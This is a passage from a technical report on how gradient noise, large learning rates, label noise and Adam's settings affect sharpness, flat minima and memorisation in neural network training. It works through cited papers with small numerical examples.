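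The network quickly leaves a solution that exceeds the limit. If the Frobenius norm is 80 and the limit is 40, the expected loss at least quadruples at each step. It grows from 0.000001 to 1 in about ten steps, and starting from a loss a million times lower adds only about ten more. Ma and Ying argue that this logarithmic dependence on the starting loss fits the fast escapes seen in experiments better than the exponential escape times of diffusion theory.

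### Catapults

Linear stability predicts that a network will leave a sharp region, but not where it will go. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found a model in which one can follow the whole departure. It is a linear network with one hidden layer of width n, trained to output 0 for a single input. If f is its output, the loss is f²/2. Let λ be the squared length of the gradient of f, which equals the largest Hessian eigenvalue when the loss is zero. The exact updates under full-batch descent are

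fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/n)fₜ

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4).

If η is below 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial curvature, a wide network converges with little change in λ. If η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the output grows at first. This growth also lowers the curvature, because the factor ηλ − 4 in the second equation is negative. Once λ is below 2/η, the loss can fall to zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. If η is above 4/λ₀, the curvature rises together with the output, and training diverges.

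For example, with n = 100, η = 1, f₀ = 1 and λ₀ = 3, the loss rises from 0.5 to about 41 in four steps, while λ falls to 2.2. One step later λ is 0.7, below the limit of 2. The loss then falls towards zero and λ settles near 0.18. This calculation has no gradient noise, so the flatter solution comes entirely from the large step.

Real networks behaved similarly, although those with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, could train with learning rates up to about 12/λ₀. On 512 MNIST digits, a network trained with full-batch descent had its best test accuracy in the catapult range. The researchers also compared CIFAR-10 runs with the same training time, measured as steps multiplied by η. A large residual network still did best in the catapult range, but a smaller convolutional network's accuracy was flat up to the maximum learning rate and did not correlate with curvature.

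These experiments used the squared loss. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) found a catapult effect with logistic and exponential losses too, provided the data met certain conditions on how well a linear rule could separate the classes.

The initial rise in loss lasted fewer than ten steps in the networks that Lewkowycz and colleagues tested. This was long before the networks could have memorised the training set, so the rise is evidence that large steps steer a network early in training, but not that they move it out of a memorising solution later.

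### The edge of stability

A network can also reach the stability limit from below. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) describes a 2021 finding by Cohen and colleagues that, during full-batch training, the largest Hessian eigenvalue tends to rise to 2/η and then hover there. The loss fluctuates but keeps falling over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability. A large learning rate therefore keeps the network out of sharper regions throughout training, so it may never enter a sharp solution that it would otherwise have to leave.

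Linear theory predicts runaway growth once the sharpness passes 2/η, so it doesn't explain why the sharpness hovers near that value. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) builds on an explanation by Damian and colleagues. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction. Ordinary descent raises the sharpness by ηp per step, where p is the rate of sharpening. When the sharpness passes 2/η, the network begins to oscillate and x² grows. Because the curvature varies from place to place, these oscillations push the network towards flatter regions and lower the sharpness by ηrx²/2 per step, where r is the strength of the push. The two effects balance when x² = 2p/r.

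Batch noise makes the oscillations larger. If the noise has variance σ² along the sharpest direction, it adds η²σ² to the mean of x² at every step. The balance then requires the rest of the update to shrink x², which happens only when the sharpness is below 2/η. Liao and colleagues find that it settles at about

2/η − ηrσ²/(4p).

Halving the batch size doubles σ², so it would double the gap if p and r stayed the same. Andreyev and Beneventano found that sharpness settled lower with smaller batches, but the gap did not scale as a fixed power of the batch size. The rates p and r may well depend on the path training took.

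### The edge of stochastic stability

If the largest eigenvalue stays below 2/η, the full-batch limit cannot be what constrains SGD. Andreyev and Beneventano looked for a quantity that does reach 2/η, and found one by measuring the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's own gradient. They define Batch Sharpness as

E[g_BᵀH_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²],

where H_B is the Hessian of the loss on batch B and the averages are over random batches. In the two-example problem with B = 1, Batch Sharpness is 1 for curvatures 1 and 1, and 2 for curvatures 0 and 2. Setting these equal to 2/η gives stability limits of η = 2 and η = 1, which match the exact condition.

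This agreement does not always hold. With curvatures 0.5 and 2.5, Batch Sharpness is about 2.42, but the mean squared distance starts to grow only when 2/η falls below about 2.17. We should therefore treat Batch Sharpness as an indicator rather than an exact limit.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, Batch Sharpness rose during training and then hovered near 2/η for a range of batch sizes, learning rates and architectures. Andreyev and Beneventano call this the edge of stochastic stability. To test whether the network was at a stability limit, they changed η or B partway through training. Raising η or reducing B made the loss spike before training settled again, even though the largest eigenvalue was below both the old and the new value of 2/η. Lowering η let the sharpness start rising again.

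They also replaced the batches with full-batch descent plus artificial Gaussian noise. Unlike small batches, this did not keep the largest eigenvalue well below 2/η. Noise that randomly reweighted the training examples did keep it there, because it changed both the gradient and the curvature from step to step. The result supports the conclusion from the two-example problem and is a serious problem for diffusion models of SGD, which usually include only the average curvature. The experiments covered only image classification, mostly with a squared loss and a constant learning rate on a subset of 8,000 images.

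Most practical training also uses momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous update to the current one. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of momentum reverses with batch size. Batch Sharpness settled near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and near 2(1 + β)/η for large ones. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, these levels are 20 and 380, compared with 200 without momentum. Momentum therefore pushes small-batch training towards flatter regions and lets large-batch training enter sharper ones. Much practical training on CIFAR-10 uses batch sizes between these extremes.

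### When the memorising solution is too sharp

Stability can prevent memorisation only if the memorising solutions are sharper or less uniform than the generalising ones, and sometimes they are not. In the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from the start of the report, every perfect fit has the same Hessian, so no learning rate can separate the generalising solution (2, 0) from the memorising solution (0, 2). In the model abx, a learning rate of 0.1 excludes a = 10, b = 0.1 but permits a = b = 1, which gives the same predictions. To rule out memorisation, one has to show that every parameter setting that produces the memorising function is unstable.

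In *Taking a Big Step*, Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) do this for a simple kind of diffusion model. Such a model generates data by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. Its training method, denoising score matching, adds noise to the training examples and trains a network to estimate the score, the slope of the log-density of the noisy data. The generator uses the score to move a noisy point in a direction that makes it more plausible.

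If the method scales each point xᵢ in a finite training set by μ and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the optimal score at y is exactly (μx̄(y) − y)/σ², where x̄(y) is an average of the training points, weighted towards those whose scaled positions are near y. A generator that uses this score reproduces the training data, so the optimal score is a memorising solution.

This function bends very sharply when σ is small. For two neighbouring training points a distance 1 apart, with μ close to 1 and σ = 0.1, the score has a slope of about −100 near either point, where x̄ hardly changes. Halfway between them, x̄ switches from one point to the other and the slope is about +2,400. With σ = 0.05, the two slopes are −400 and about +39,600. A network has to reproduce all these bends to copy the data.

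The proof concerns a two-layer ReLU network on one-dimensional data. To fit the optimal score closely, the network's function must bend by a total of order 1/σ². Sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, limits this bending, apart from terms that vanish as the fit improves. Linear stability limits the sharpness, so the function can bend by only about 1/(2η) in total. A linearly stable solution therefore cannot fit the optimal score closely when η is much larger than σ².

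The main theorem considers n distinct training points whose smallest spacing is Δ. It applies when σ is below some level that depends on μ and the data, and when

η > 2¹²σ²/(μn²Δ).

Then every linearly stable local minimum has a loss that exceeds the optimum by more than

πn⁵μ³Δ³ / (2³⁶ √e A⁴σ⁴),

where A is the largest size the output weights can have. The input weights are fixed at +1 or −1, and the minimum must not lie on the boundary set by A.

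The guaranteed gap is positive but can be extremely small. The researchers suggest choosing A proportional to 1/σ⁶ so that the network can represent the optimal score. The gap then shrinks like σ²⁰, so halving σ makes it about a million times smaller. The theorem therefore rules out an exact copy of the memorising score, but not a very close one.

The theorem does not depend on gradient noise either. Wu, Marion and colleagues note that the proof also works for gradient descent without sampling noise, and they attribute the effect to the large learning rate. The theorem applies a full-batch stability limit to a case where memorisation requires a sharp solution.

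Their experiments found a stronger effect than the theorem guarantees. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden units and gave runs with smaller learning rates proportionally more epochs. With 20 one-dimensional training points, the learned score came closer to the optimal one as the learning rate fell, and the same pattern appeared in ten dimensions. They also trained a generator on ten points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. It produced points close to the training data at a learning rate of 0.05, while its output at a learning rate of 2 was closer to the true distribution.

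That success may be partly due to the choice of data. As the learning rate rises, the stability limit pushes the score towards a straight line, and the best linear score generates a Gaussian distribution fitted to the training points. This suits Gaussian data but would blur data in separate clusters. Wu, Marion and colleagues say their results do not guarantee better samples at larger learning rates, and they leave open how the amount of data and its dimension affect the limit.

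## Which solution does noise favour once the training loss is close to zero?

Stability limits rule out some solutions that fit the training data perfectly, but many usually remain. These form a connected surface, and noise can make the parameters drift along it. Whether this drift has a preferred direction depends on effects that are tiny in a single step but add up over thousands of steps.

### A modified loss

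With infinitely small steps, training would follow the gradient exactly, along a path called gradient flow. Real steps depart from that path because the gradient is out of date by the end of each step. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated where an average epoch of shuffled SGD ends. It ends close to the path of gradient flow on a modified loss:

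L(θ) + (η/4) × the mean of ‖g_B(θ)‖² over the batches of the epoch.

The extra term penalises parameters where the loss on individual batches is steep, even if the slopes cancel when averaged over all the data.

An epoch of two batches shows where the term comes from. Let the batches have gradients g₁ and g₂ and Hessians H₁ and H₂ at the starting point θ. After a step on the first batch, the second batch's gradient is about g₂ − ηH₂g₁, so the epoch ends at θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁. In the reverse order the last term is η²H₁g₂, and the average over both orders is (η²/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂). Gradient flow on the original loss would instead give (η²/2)(H₁ + H₂)(g₁ + g₂). The SGD average lacks the terms H₁g₁ and H₂g₂ because a batch's gradient stays fixed during its own step. H₁g₁ is half the gradient of ‖g₁‖², so leaving it out has the same effect as pushing towards smaller ‖g₁‖².

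Averaged over random batches, the penalty splits into two parts:

(η/4)‖g‖² + (η/4)(1/B − 1/N) tr K,

where K is the covariance of the individual gradients from the first section. Full-batch descent has only the first part. The second comes from gradient noise, and for small batches it is proportional to η/B. For the four examples with gradients −3, −1, 1 and 7, the mean squared batch gradient is 1 with the full batch, 5.67 with B = 2 and 15 with B = 1.

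Smith and colleagues tested the idea on a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 by adding the penalty to the loss explicitly, with its own coefficient in place of η. This raised test accuracy at a small learning rate of 2⁻⁹, and the best coefficient, 2⁻⁶, was equal to the best learning rate for ordinary training.

In another experiment, SGD took 16 small steps on each batch before drawing the next one. Diffusion theory treats these like one step 16 times as large, because the movement and the noise are the same to first order. However, the penalty in the modified loss is 16 times weaker. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%. For this network, at least, the benefit of SGD seems to come more from finite steps on noisy batches than from the noise temperature in diffusion theory.

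The derivation is seriously limited because it assumes that η times the number of batches per epoch is small. With 50,000 images, B = 32 and η = 2⁻⁶, that product is about 24. The derivation also describes only the average path, not how far individual runs deviate from it.

When a network memorises the training set and fits every example perfectly, every gradient is zero and so is the penalty, so the modified loss is the same for all perfect fits. The network keeps drifting only if something keeps producing errors. Theorists often use label noise for this, making a small random change to the training targets at every step.

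### Drift that leaves the function unchanged

The model abx from the first section, trained to output 1 for the input 1, shows how label noise works. With the loss (ab − 1)²/2, the perfect fits lie on the curve ab = 1, and the Hessian's trace at such a point is a² + b². It is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). (The eigenvalues in the first section were twice as large because that loss had no factor of ½.)

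Let e be the output minus the noisy target. One step changes a by −ηeb and b by −ηea, and multiplying out gives an exact rule:

a² − b² ← (1 − η²e²)(a² − b²).

Without label noise, e is zero at a perfect fit, so the parameters stay at (10, 0.1). Label noise keeps making e non-zero, which shrinks a² − b² while the gradient keeps ab near 1, so the parameters move along the curve towards (1, 1). With η = 0.01 and a target that is randomly 0.5 or 1.5 at each step, a² − b² takes about 160,000 steps to fall from 100 to 1.

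Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved a general version. If the label noise has variance σ² and training starts near a perfect fit, SGD comes close to a stationary point of

L(θ) + (ησ²/B) R(θ),

where R is a quarter of the Hessian's trace when η is small. A stationary point is a place where the slope is zero, which need not be the lowest point. For abx with B = 1, the extra term is (ησ²/4)(a² + b²), exactly what the modified loss of Smith and colleagues gives. At larger learning rates, R penalises big eigenvalues disproportionately. With η = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 1 contributes 0.26 instead of 0.25, but an eigenvalue of 19, just below the stability limit, contributes 15 instead of 4.75.

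The example also illustrates a well-known objection to explaining generalisation by flatness, which *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) raised. The drift made the solution 50 times flatter without changing any predictions. Multiplying a and dividing b by the same large number, such as 1,000, would also leave the predictions unchanged, but could make the solution arbitrarily sharp.

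### Drift that changes the predictions

In other models, the same drift does change the function. One example is the earlier two-input linear model with its weights written as squares, so that the output is v₁²x₁ + v₂²x₂. If the model is trained on one example with inputs (1, 2) and target 2, the weights w₁ = v₁² and w₂ = v₂² fit it whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. At these solutions, the Hessian's trace is 4(w₁ + 4w₂).

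| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Hessian trace | Output for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 16 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 12 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 8 | 2 |

Label noise moves the model from (1, 0.5) towards (2, 0), which uses only one input. Each step multiplies vᵢ by 1 − 2ηexᵢ, so the noise in a parameter is proportional to its value. Such noise shrinks the parameter, because a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original value, and a 20% rise and fall leaves 96%. The second parameter has the larger input and therefore larger swings, so it shrinks faster, and the gradient increases the first, which maintains the fit.

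The drift has turned a wrong solution into one that generalises if the true rule is "twice the first input", but it has made the prediction for (1, 0) worse if the true rule is "the second input", because the correct answer is then 0.

HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Shape Matters* that the drift helps when the true solution is sparse, meaning that only a few inputs affect the target. They studied the same kind of model, a diagonal linear network, in which each input has its own parameters and no connections to the others. The model has d inputs, r of which affect the target, and is trained on far fewer than d examples. With random Gaussian inputs, the Hessian's trace is roughly proportional to the sum of the weights vᵢ², and minimising such a sum is a standard way to find sparse solutions.

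Under their theorem, SGD with label noise recovers the true parameters to any chosen accuracy, with probability at least 0.9, from about r² examples (ignoring logarithmic factors). The starting parameters can be very large, but the label noise must be large enough to match, and the learning rate must fall in three stages. Without noise, gradient descent from the same starting parameters fits the training data perfectly but ends close to where it began and generalises badly.

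Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction doesn't solve the problem. When the number of examples is at most d/3, the equilibrium distribution exp(−L/T) has infinite total weight at every temperature, even if the true parameters are all zero. The runs therefore never settle, and in simulations the parameters diverged. HaoChen and colleagues found a similar contrast when training VGG-19, an image network, on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. Adding label noise to large-batch training improved validation accuracy by around 15%, enough to match small-batch training, while Gaussian noise of the best strength improved it by around 2%.

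Damian and colleagues tested whether label noise could improve networks that already fitted their data. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 100% training accuracy in two ways. Full-batch descent gave a test accuracy of 76%, and training on random labels before the true ones gave 48%. They then continued training from each solution with a batch size of 256 and a 20% chance of flipping each label. Test accuracy rose to the level of ordinary SGD from random parameters when they started from the full-batch solution, and to within one percentage point of that level when they started from the random-label solution. Accuracy rose as the Hessian's trace fell. These gains are much larger than the one-point gains that Wu, Ma and E obtained through instability, but they required adding label noise, which ordinary training does not have.

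Batch noise alone is less dependable because it vanishes at a perfect fit. It can also make SGD cycle for ever, as in an example that Damian and colleagues construct, so no fixed quantity like R can describe in general which solutions it leads to.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that without label noise, SGD on fresh data ends at the same solution as gradient flow. With label noise, the final parameters follow an approximate Gibbs–Boltzmann distribution. Their analysis assumes balanced layers, which in the model abx means a² = b², so it applies only after the drift from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) is over.

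### Large steps can keep the noise going

Ordinary training can produce something close to label noise if the loss stays well above zero. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) show in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that an SGD step on one example is identical to a full-batch step with altered labels. The altered labels multiply the chosen example's error by N, the number of training examples, and match the network's predictions on the remaining examples, which therefore contribute nothing to the gradient. The variance of this label noise is proportional to the training loss.

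With a large learning rate, the parameters can bounce between the two sides of a valley in the loss surface, so the loss levels off instead of falling. The noise then keeps a roughly constant strength and can move the parameters slowly along the valley. Lowering the learning rate later lets the network fit the data from the point the parameters have reached.

When a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 without momentum or data augmentation, its test error ranged from 12% to 35% depending on the learning rate and its schedule. Keeping the learning rate high for longer lowered the final test error, even though the training loss did not fall in the meantime.

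Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the improvement by sparse features, meaning that only a few distinct features are active for any one input. The theory is well developed for diagonal linear networks, where the noise shrinks the unneeded weights towards zero, much as in the example above. For general networks, they conjecture that the noise reduces the size of the output's gradient with respect to each parameter. A ReLU unit has a smaller gradient if fewer training inputs activate it, so units would specialise. Their experiments on networks of increasing complexity agree with the conjecture but do not prove it.

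Large steps may not be enough to improve generalisation without gradient noise. In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) review earlier theory in which large steps improve SGD on sparse problems but make full-batch gradient descent worse. They also simulate SGD with large fixed steps and find periods in which the loss rises sharply while the Hessian's trace drops, which a theory that assumes infinitely small steps would not predict.

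The plateau comes before the network has fitted its data, so this mechanism is prevention rather than escape.

### Do flatter solutions generalise better?

One answer to Dinh and colleagues is to measure sharpness in a way that rescaling cannot change. Adaptive sharpness changes each parameter in proportion to its size and records how much the loss rises. In the model abx, the average-case version multiplies the Hessian's diagonal entries, b² and a², by a² and b² respectively, and adds the products. The result, 2a²b², equals 2 at both (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

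Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error in modern networks. They compared only models with the same architecture and training set, and measured how closely the rankings by sharpness and by error agreed. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of regularisation and data augmentation, the correlation was close to zero or negative. They also examined pretrained image and language models fine-tuned on new tasks. Overall, sharpness tracked training settings such as the learning rate better than it tracked generalisation. In several cases, sharper models did better on test data from a different distribution than the training data.

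This weakens the common argument that large learning rates and small batches generalise better because they find flatter solutions. The learning rate can affect sharpness and test error separately, so flatter solutions have lower test error in some experiments but not in others. Andriushchenko and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which they knew what determined generalisation, and found that the right measure of sharpness depended heavily on the data. Similarly, the flattest solution in the table above is right for one rule and wrong for another.

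### Noise can also favour sharper solutions

SGD prefers flat solutions only under certain conditions. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) start from the modified loss of Smith and colleagues and take the limit of small learning rates. Among the solutions with the lowest loss, SGD then selects the one with the smallest gradient fluctuation, which is the mean squared norm of the batch gradients. When a network has more than one output, this solution may not be the flattest.

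A small case shows why. Suppose a network has two independent inputs with variance 1, and its targets are the inputs themselves plus label noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The first layer multiplies the inputs by 1/p and 1/q, and the second multiplies the results by p and q. Every choice of p and q gives the same function. For a batch of one, the sharpness (the Hessian's trace) and the fluctuation are

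T = 2(p² + q²) + 2(1/p² + 1/q²)

S = 2(σ₁²p² + σ₂²q²) + (σ₁² + σ₂²)(1/p² + 1/q²).

If both outputs have the same noise variance σ², then S = σ²T, so minimising the fluctuation also minimises the sharpness. If the second output is noisier, a large q increases the fluctuation more than a large p does, so the fluctuation and the sharpness have their minima at different points.

| Noise (σ₁, σ₂) | p² with least fluctuation | q² with least fluctuation | Sharpness there | Lowest possible sharpness |
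|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| (1, 10) | 7.1 | 0.71 | 18.7 | 8 |
| (1, 100) | 70.7 | 0.71 | 146 | 8 |

In the second row, the solution that SGD selects has a lower fluctuation than the flattest solution (313 versus 404) but more than twice its sharpness.

Xu and colleagues solve the problem exactly for linear networks with any number of layers D, and these values match their formula. All the solutions with the smallest fluctuation have the same sharpness, wherever training began. They are the flattest solutions only if the label noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong and uncorrelated across the outputs. Otherwise, let κ be the largest noise variance divided by the smallest. The sharpness then lies between constant multiples of D√κ and Dκ, provided the noise and the target function have full rank. It therefore has no upper limit as the noise becomes more unequal. (The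 paper's introduction calls the relationship inverse, but its theorem and experiments both have sharpness rising with κ.)

If the data determines the final sharpness, sharpness will rise or fall during training depending on whether the network starts below or above that value. Neither trend therefore shows that noise generally favours sharper or flatter solutions. The increase caused by noise is also separate from the rise towards the edge of stability, because it needs batch noise and can happen at very small learning rates.

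To check the theory, the researchers trained three-layer linear networks on a continuous supply of new examples. With equal noise on two outputs, the sharpness settled at the predicted minimum. When the noise on the two outputs had standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, the sharpness kept rising, but it stopped rising when they switched from SGD to gradient descent on a fixed batch of 1,000 examples.

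They then moved to nonlinear networks:

- A ReLU network with four hidden units learned to imitate a larger one with 100. Noise of 3 and 0.03 on its two outputs made it sharper than noise of 3 on both.
- For a ReLU network trained on MNIST, they added noise to the class labels, ten times as strong for five of the digits as for the other five. This network also became sharper than one with equal noise on all ten.
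- A small transformer had noise of 4 on one output and 0.04 on the rest, and again sharpened more than with equal noise.

A recurrent network behaved similarly. Across the nonlinear architectures, with both squared loss and cross-entropy, sharpness increased as the noise became more unequal, then levelled off. Xu and colleagues attribute the levelling off to limited training time, since very unequal noise slows the drift.

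These experiments support the claim about sharpness but provide almost no evidence about memorisation. In the linear model, every solution with the lowest loss computes the same function on the training inputs, so a sharper one need not be worse. The networks that imitated larger ones trained on fresh examples, which they could not memorise, and the researchers measured the Hessian rather than test accuracy. The theory also includes only the leading effect of a small learning rate. Xu and colleagues suggest that a very large learning rate might suppress the preference for sharpness.

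They also suggest that unequal noise could explain why transformers sharpen when trained on language. A word such as "the" is often easy to predict, while nouns and verbs are much harder, so some outputs are far noisier than others. They did not test this on a real language model.

### What changes with Adam

Most of this theory concerns plain SGD, but developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, control how quickly older gradients lose weight in these averages. The common defaults of 0.9 and 0.999 correspond to averaging over about 10 and 1,000 steps.

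Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, work out how this memory modifies the loss. Without batch noise, the correction is proportional to

β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)

multiplied by the slope of ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. They use ‖g‖₁ as a stand-in for sharpness, because it determines how fast the loss can rise when every parameter changes by a small amount. A positive coefficient penalises sharpness and a negative one rewards it. The defaults give 9 − 999 = −990, so full-batch Adam is pushed towards sharper regions. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, a common choice for large language models, the coefficient is only −10, and with β₁ = β₂ it is zero.

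Batch noise adds a penalty on sharpness that grows as the batch shrinks. The size of the penalty depends on the simple noise scale, which is the total variance of the individual gradients divided by the squared length of the full gradient. With β₁ fixed at 0.9, the best β₂ switches from large to small at a batch size of about twice this scale. If the noise scale is 500, for example, a large β₂ such as 0.999 works best for batches much smaller than 1,000, and a β₂ close to β₁ works best for much larger batches.

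In Adam, a smaller batch works against a preference for sharpness that comes from the optimiser's memory of past gradients, and the balance between the two depends on β₁ and β₂. The theory of plain SGD might suggest instead that a smaller batch simply adds a fixed preference for flatness. An experiment that changes only the batch size and keeps the default settings may be measuring this balance as well as the noise.

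Cattaneo and Shigida trained a small transformer on WikiText-2, a modest collection of Wikipedia text, for enough epochs to overfit. A larger β₂ mostly improved the best validation result with small batches but worsened it with large ones. They found the same reversal in a language model with 280 million parameters, which had no repeated batches to memorise because it was trained in a single pass over about 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

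The theory predicts the direction of these effects but not their size. It drops higher-order noise terms, which may matter for very small batches, and replaces each parameter's noise level with one overall average. Its measure of sharpness also changes when one rescales the parameters, so Dinh and colleagues' objection applies to it too.

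## Can noise stop a network from memorising in the first place?

Noise could reduce memorisation by changing what a network learns first, without having to move it out of a bad solution. Once a network fits an example confidently, that example's gradient is close to zero, so the network learns little more from it. If a pattern learned early is enough to fit many examples, the network may therefore not learn other patterns in them. An effect early in training would fit the experiments of Yang and colleagues, in which noise moved networks between valleys mainly before the training loss became small.

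### Two patterns in the same examples

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, turned this idea into a theorem. They wanted to explain why networks trained with a small learning rate often do better early in training, even on test data, than networks trained with a large one, but fall behind soon after the large rate is lowered.

Their data contain two kinds of pattern. In the linear pattern, a weighted sum of d inputs gives the class, but the inputs are so noisy that a network needs many examples to find the weights. The three-point pattern consists of three directions very close together, with the middle one in one class and the outer two in the other. It has little noise, so a network can learn it from a few examples, but no linear rule can fit it.

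Each example contains the linear pattern, the three-point pattern, or both. The theorem uses N = d/κ² examples, where κ is small, and a fraction of about κ²/2 have only the linear pattern. With d = 1,000 and κ = 0.1, there are 100,000 examples, and 500 of them have only the linear pattern. If another 20,000 have only the three-point pattern, the remaining 79,500 have both.

With a small learning rate, the network soon learns the three-point pattern, which gives the right class for 99,500 examples. Their gradients fade before the network has learned much about the linear pattern, so it has to learn that from the other 500. These are too few to determine a rule with 1,000 weights. The network fits them without finding the rule, and it misclassifies a constant fraction of new examples that have only the linear pattern. (Li and colleagues use "memorise" for learning the three-point pattern, but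 that pattern also holds for new data. The harmful memorisation is of the 500 examples.)

A large learning rate delays learning of the three-point pattern. To separate the three directions, the network needs ReLU units that switch on between the middle one and each outer one, a gap of d^(−3/4), or about 0.006 in this example. Noisy updates keep changing which units are on, so the network cannot keep the units switching on in those gaps. It can still learn the linear pattern from all 80,000 examples that contain it, because the same linear rule works whichever units are on.

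The learning rate must then come down, because the network is still no better than chance on the 20,000 examples that have only the three-point pattern. These examples keep the average loss near 0.2 × ln 2 ≈ 0.14, and the network would misclassify about half of such examples at test time. After the drop, the units switch much less often, and the network learns the three-point pattern without losing the linear rule. Its final test error is smaller than that of the small-rate network by a factor of order κ, ignoring logarithms.

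The theorem applies to isotropic Gaussian noise added to the full gradient. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, this kind of noise did not reproduce the effect of real batch noise. The theorem therefore proves that noise can change the order of learning, but it does not prove that batch noise does so.

### A patch that small steps learn too early

Li and colleagues tested the idea by adding a 7 × 7 pixel patch to CIFAR-10 images. The patches looked almost the same for every class, but small differences between them identified the class. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 16% showed only a patch and 64% were CIFAR-10 images with a patch added. One network started with a learning rate of 0.1, which fell to 0.004 at epoch 30 of 60. Two others used 0.004 throughout, one of them with Gaussian noise added to the inputs of its activation functions until about epoch 30.

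The table gives accuracy on validation images without patches, with two control experiments for comparison.

| Learning rate | Trained with patches | Trained on 10,000 clean images | Trained on all clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, then lowered | 87.61% | 76% | 90% |
| Small | 69.89% | 65% | 83% |
| Small, with added noise | 81.36% | – | – |

The small-rate network did little better than if it had seen only the 10,000 images without patches. The large-rate network came close to its accuracy on the full clean dataset, and it learned the patch only after the rate fell. Large rates also give higher accuracy on clean data, but by 7 points rather than 18, so the patch accounts for most of the 18-point gap.

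The third network's results suggest that noise, and not just step size, delays learning of the patch. In a single trial on ordinary CIFAR-10, the same treatment raised accuracy from 84.93% to 89.65%, compared with 90.41% for a large initial learning rate. However, the noise was in the activations rather than the gradients, and none of the experiments varied the batch size. The researchers also tuned the patch so that networks would learn it differently at the two learning rates. The patch is a shortcut shared by many images, so learning it is not the same as memorising individual images.

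### Why small batches can favour shared features

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed batch size directly in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, using a model where a network can memorise each example separately. Each example is an image with two patches. One patch contains a feature that all the examples share, whose sign gives the class. The other contains a weak copy of the feature with the wrong sign, and random values at s positions that differ between examples.

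Tang and colleagues first prove their result for a simplified version of Adam, in which every parameter with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly η, then extend the proof to Adam itself. Under the simplified rule, the network's response to the feature grows by η per step, because the feature occupies one position. Its response to one example's noise grows faster, because s parameters move together. In their simulation, s was 100 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, so the response to the noise grows by about 8η in a step that includes the example.

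The simulation had 200 training examples. A batch size of 100 gives two steps per epoch, and a batch size of 2 gives 100. The feature is in every batch, but each example's noise is in only one batch per epoch. Leaving weight decay aside, one epoch has these effects:

| Batch size | Growth in response to the feature | Growth in response to one example's noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2η | about 8η |
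| 2 | 100η | about 8η |

The network therefore learns the shared feature faster than the noise when batches are small, but with large batches it learns the noise faster, and that noise contains a wrong-sign copy of the feature. If the activation function is a cube and the copy has a strength of 0.2, as in the simulation, the gradient on the feature reverses once the response to the noise is about 2.2 times the response to the feature, and the network starts to learn the feature with the wrong sign.

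Weight decay removes what the network still learns about the noise. Between an example's appearances, the only new gradient on its noise positions comes from weight decay. Adam scales this small gradient up to a full step, so with 100 batches per epoch, the 99 without the example can erase what the network learned from the one that contained it. After those 99 steps, Adam's running average retains only 0.003% of the example's gradient. With two batches per epoch, it retains 90% after one further step, which is too much for weight decay to dominate the update.

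AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient, by shrinking every weight slightly, so Adam's scaling does not amplify it. In this model, small batches slow the early fitting of noise, and weight decay later removes the noise that was still fitted, which helps prevent memorisation. With large batches, the network has already memorised the noise by the time weight decay matters. Weight decay does not reverse this, and the network settles in a nearby minimum where the noise is still memorised.

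In the simulation, every network fitted the training set perfectly. The test error was zero for both Adam and AdamW with a batch size of 2, but 95% for Adam and 55% for AdamW with a batch size of 100.

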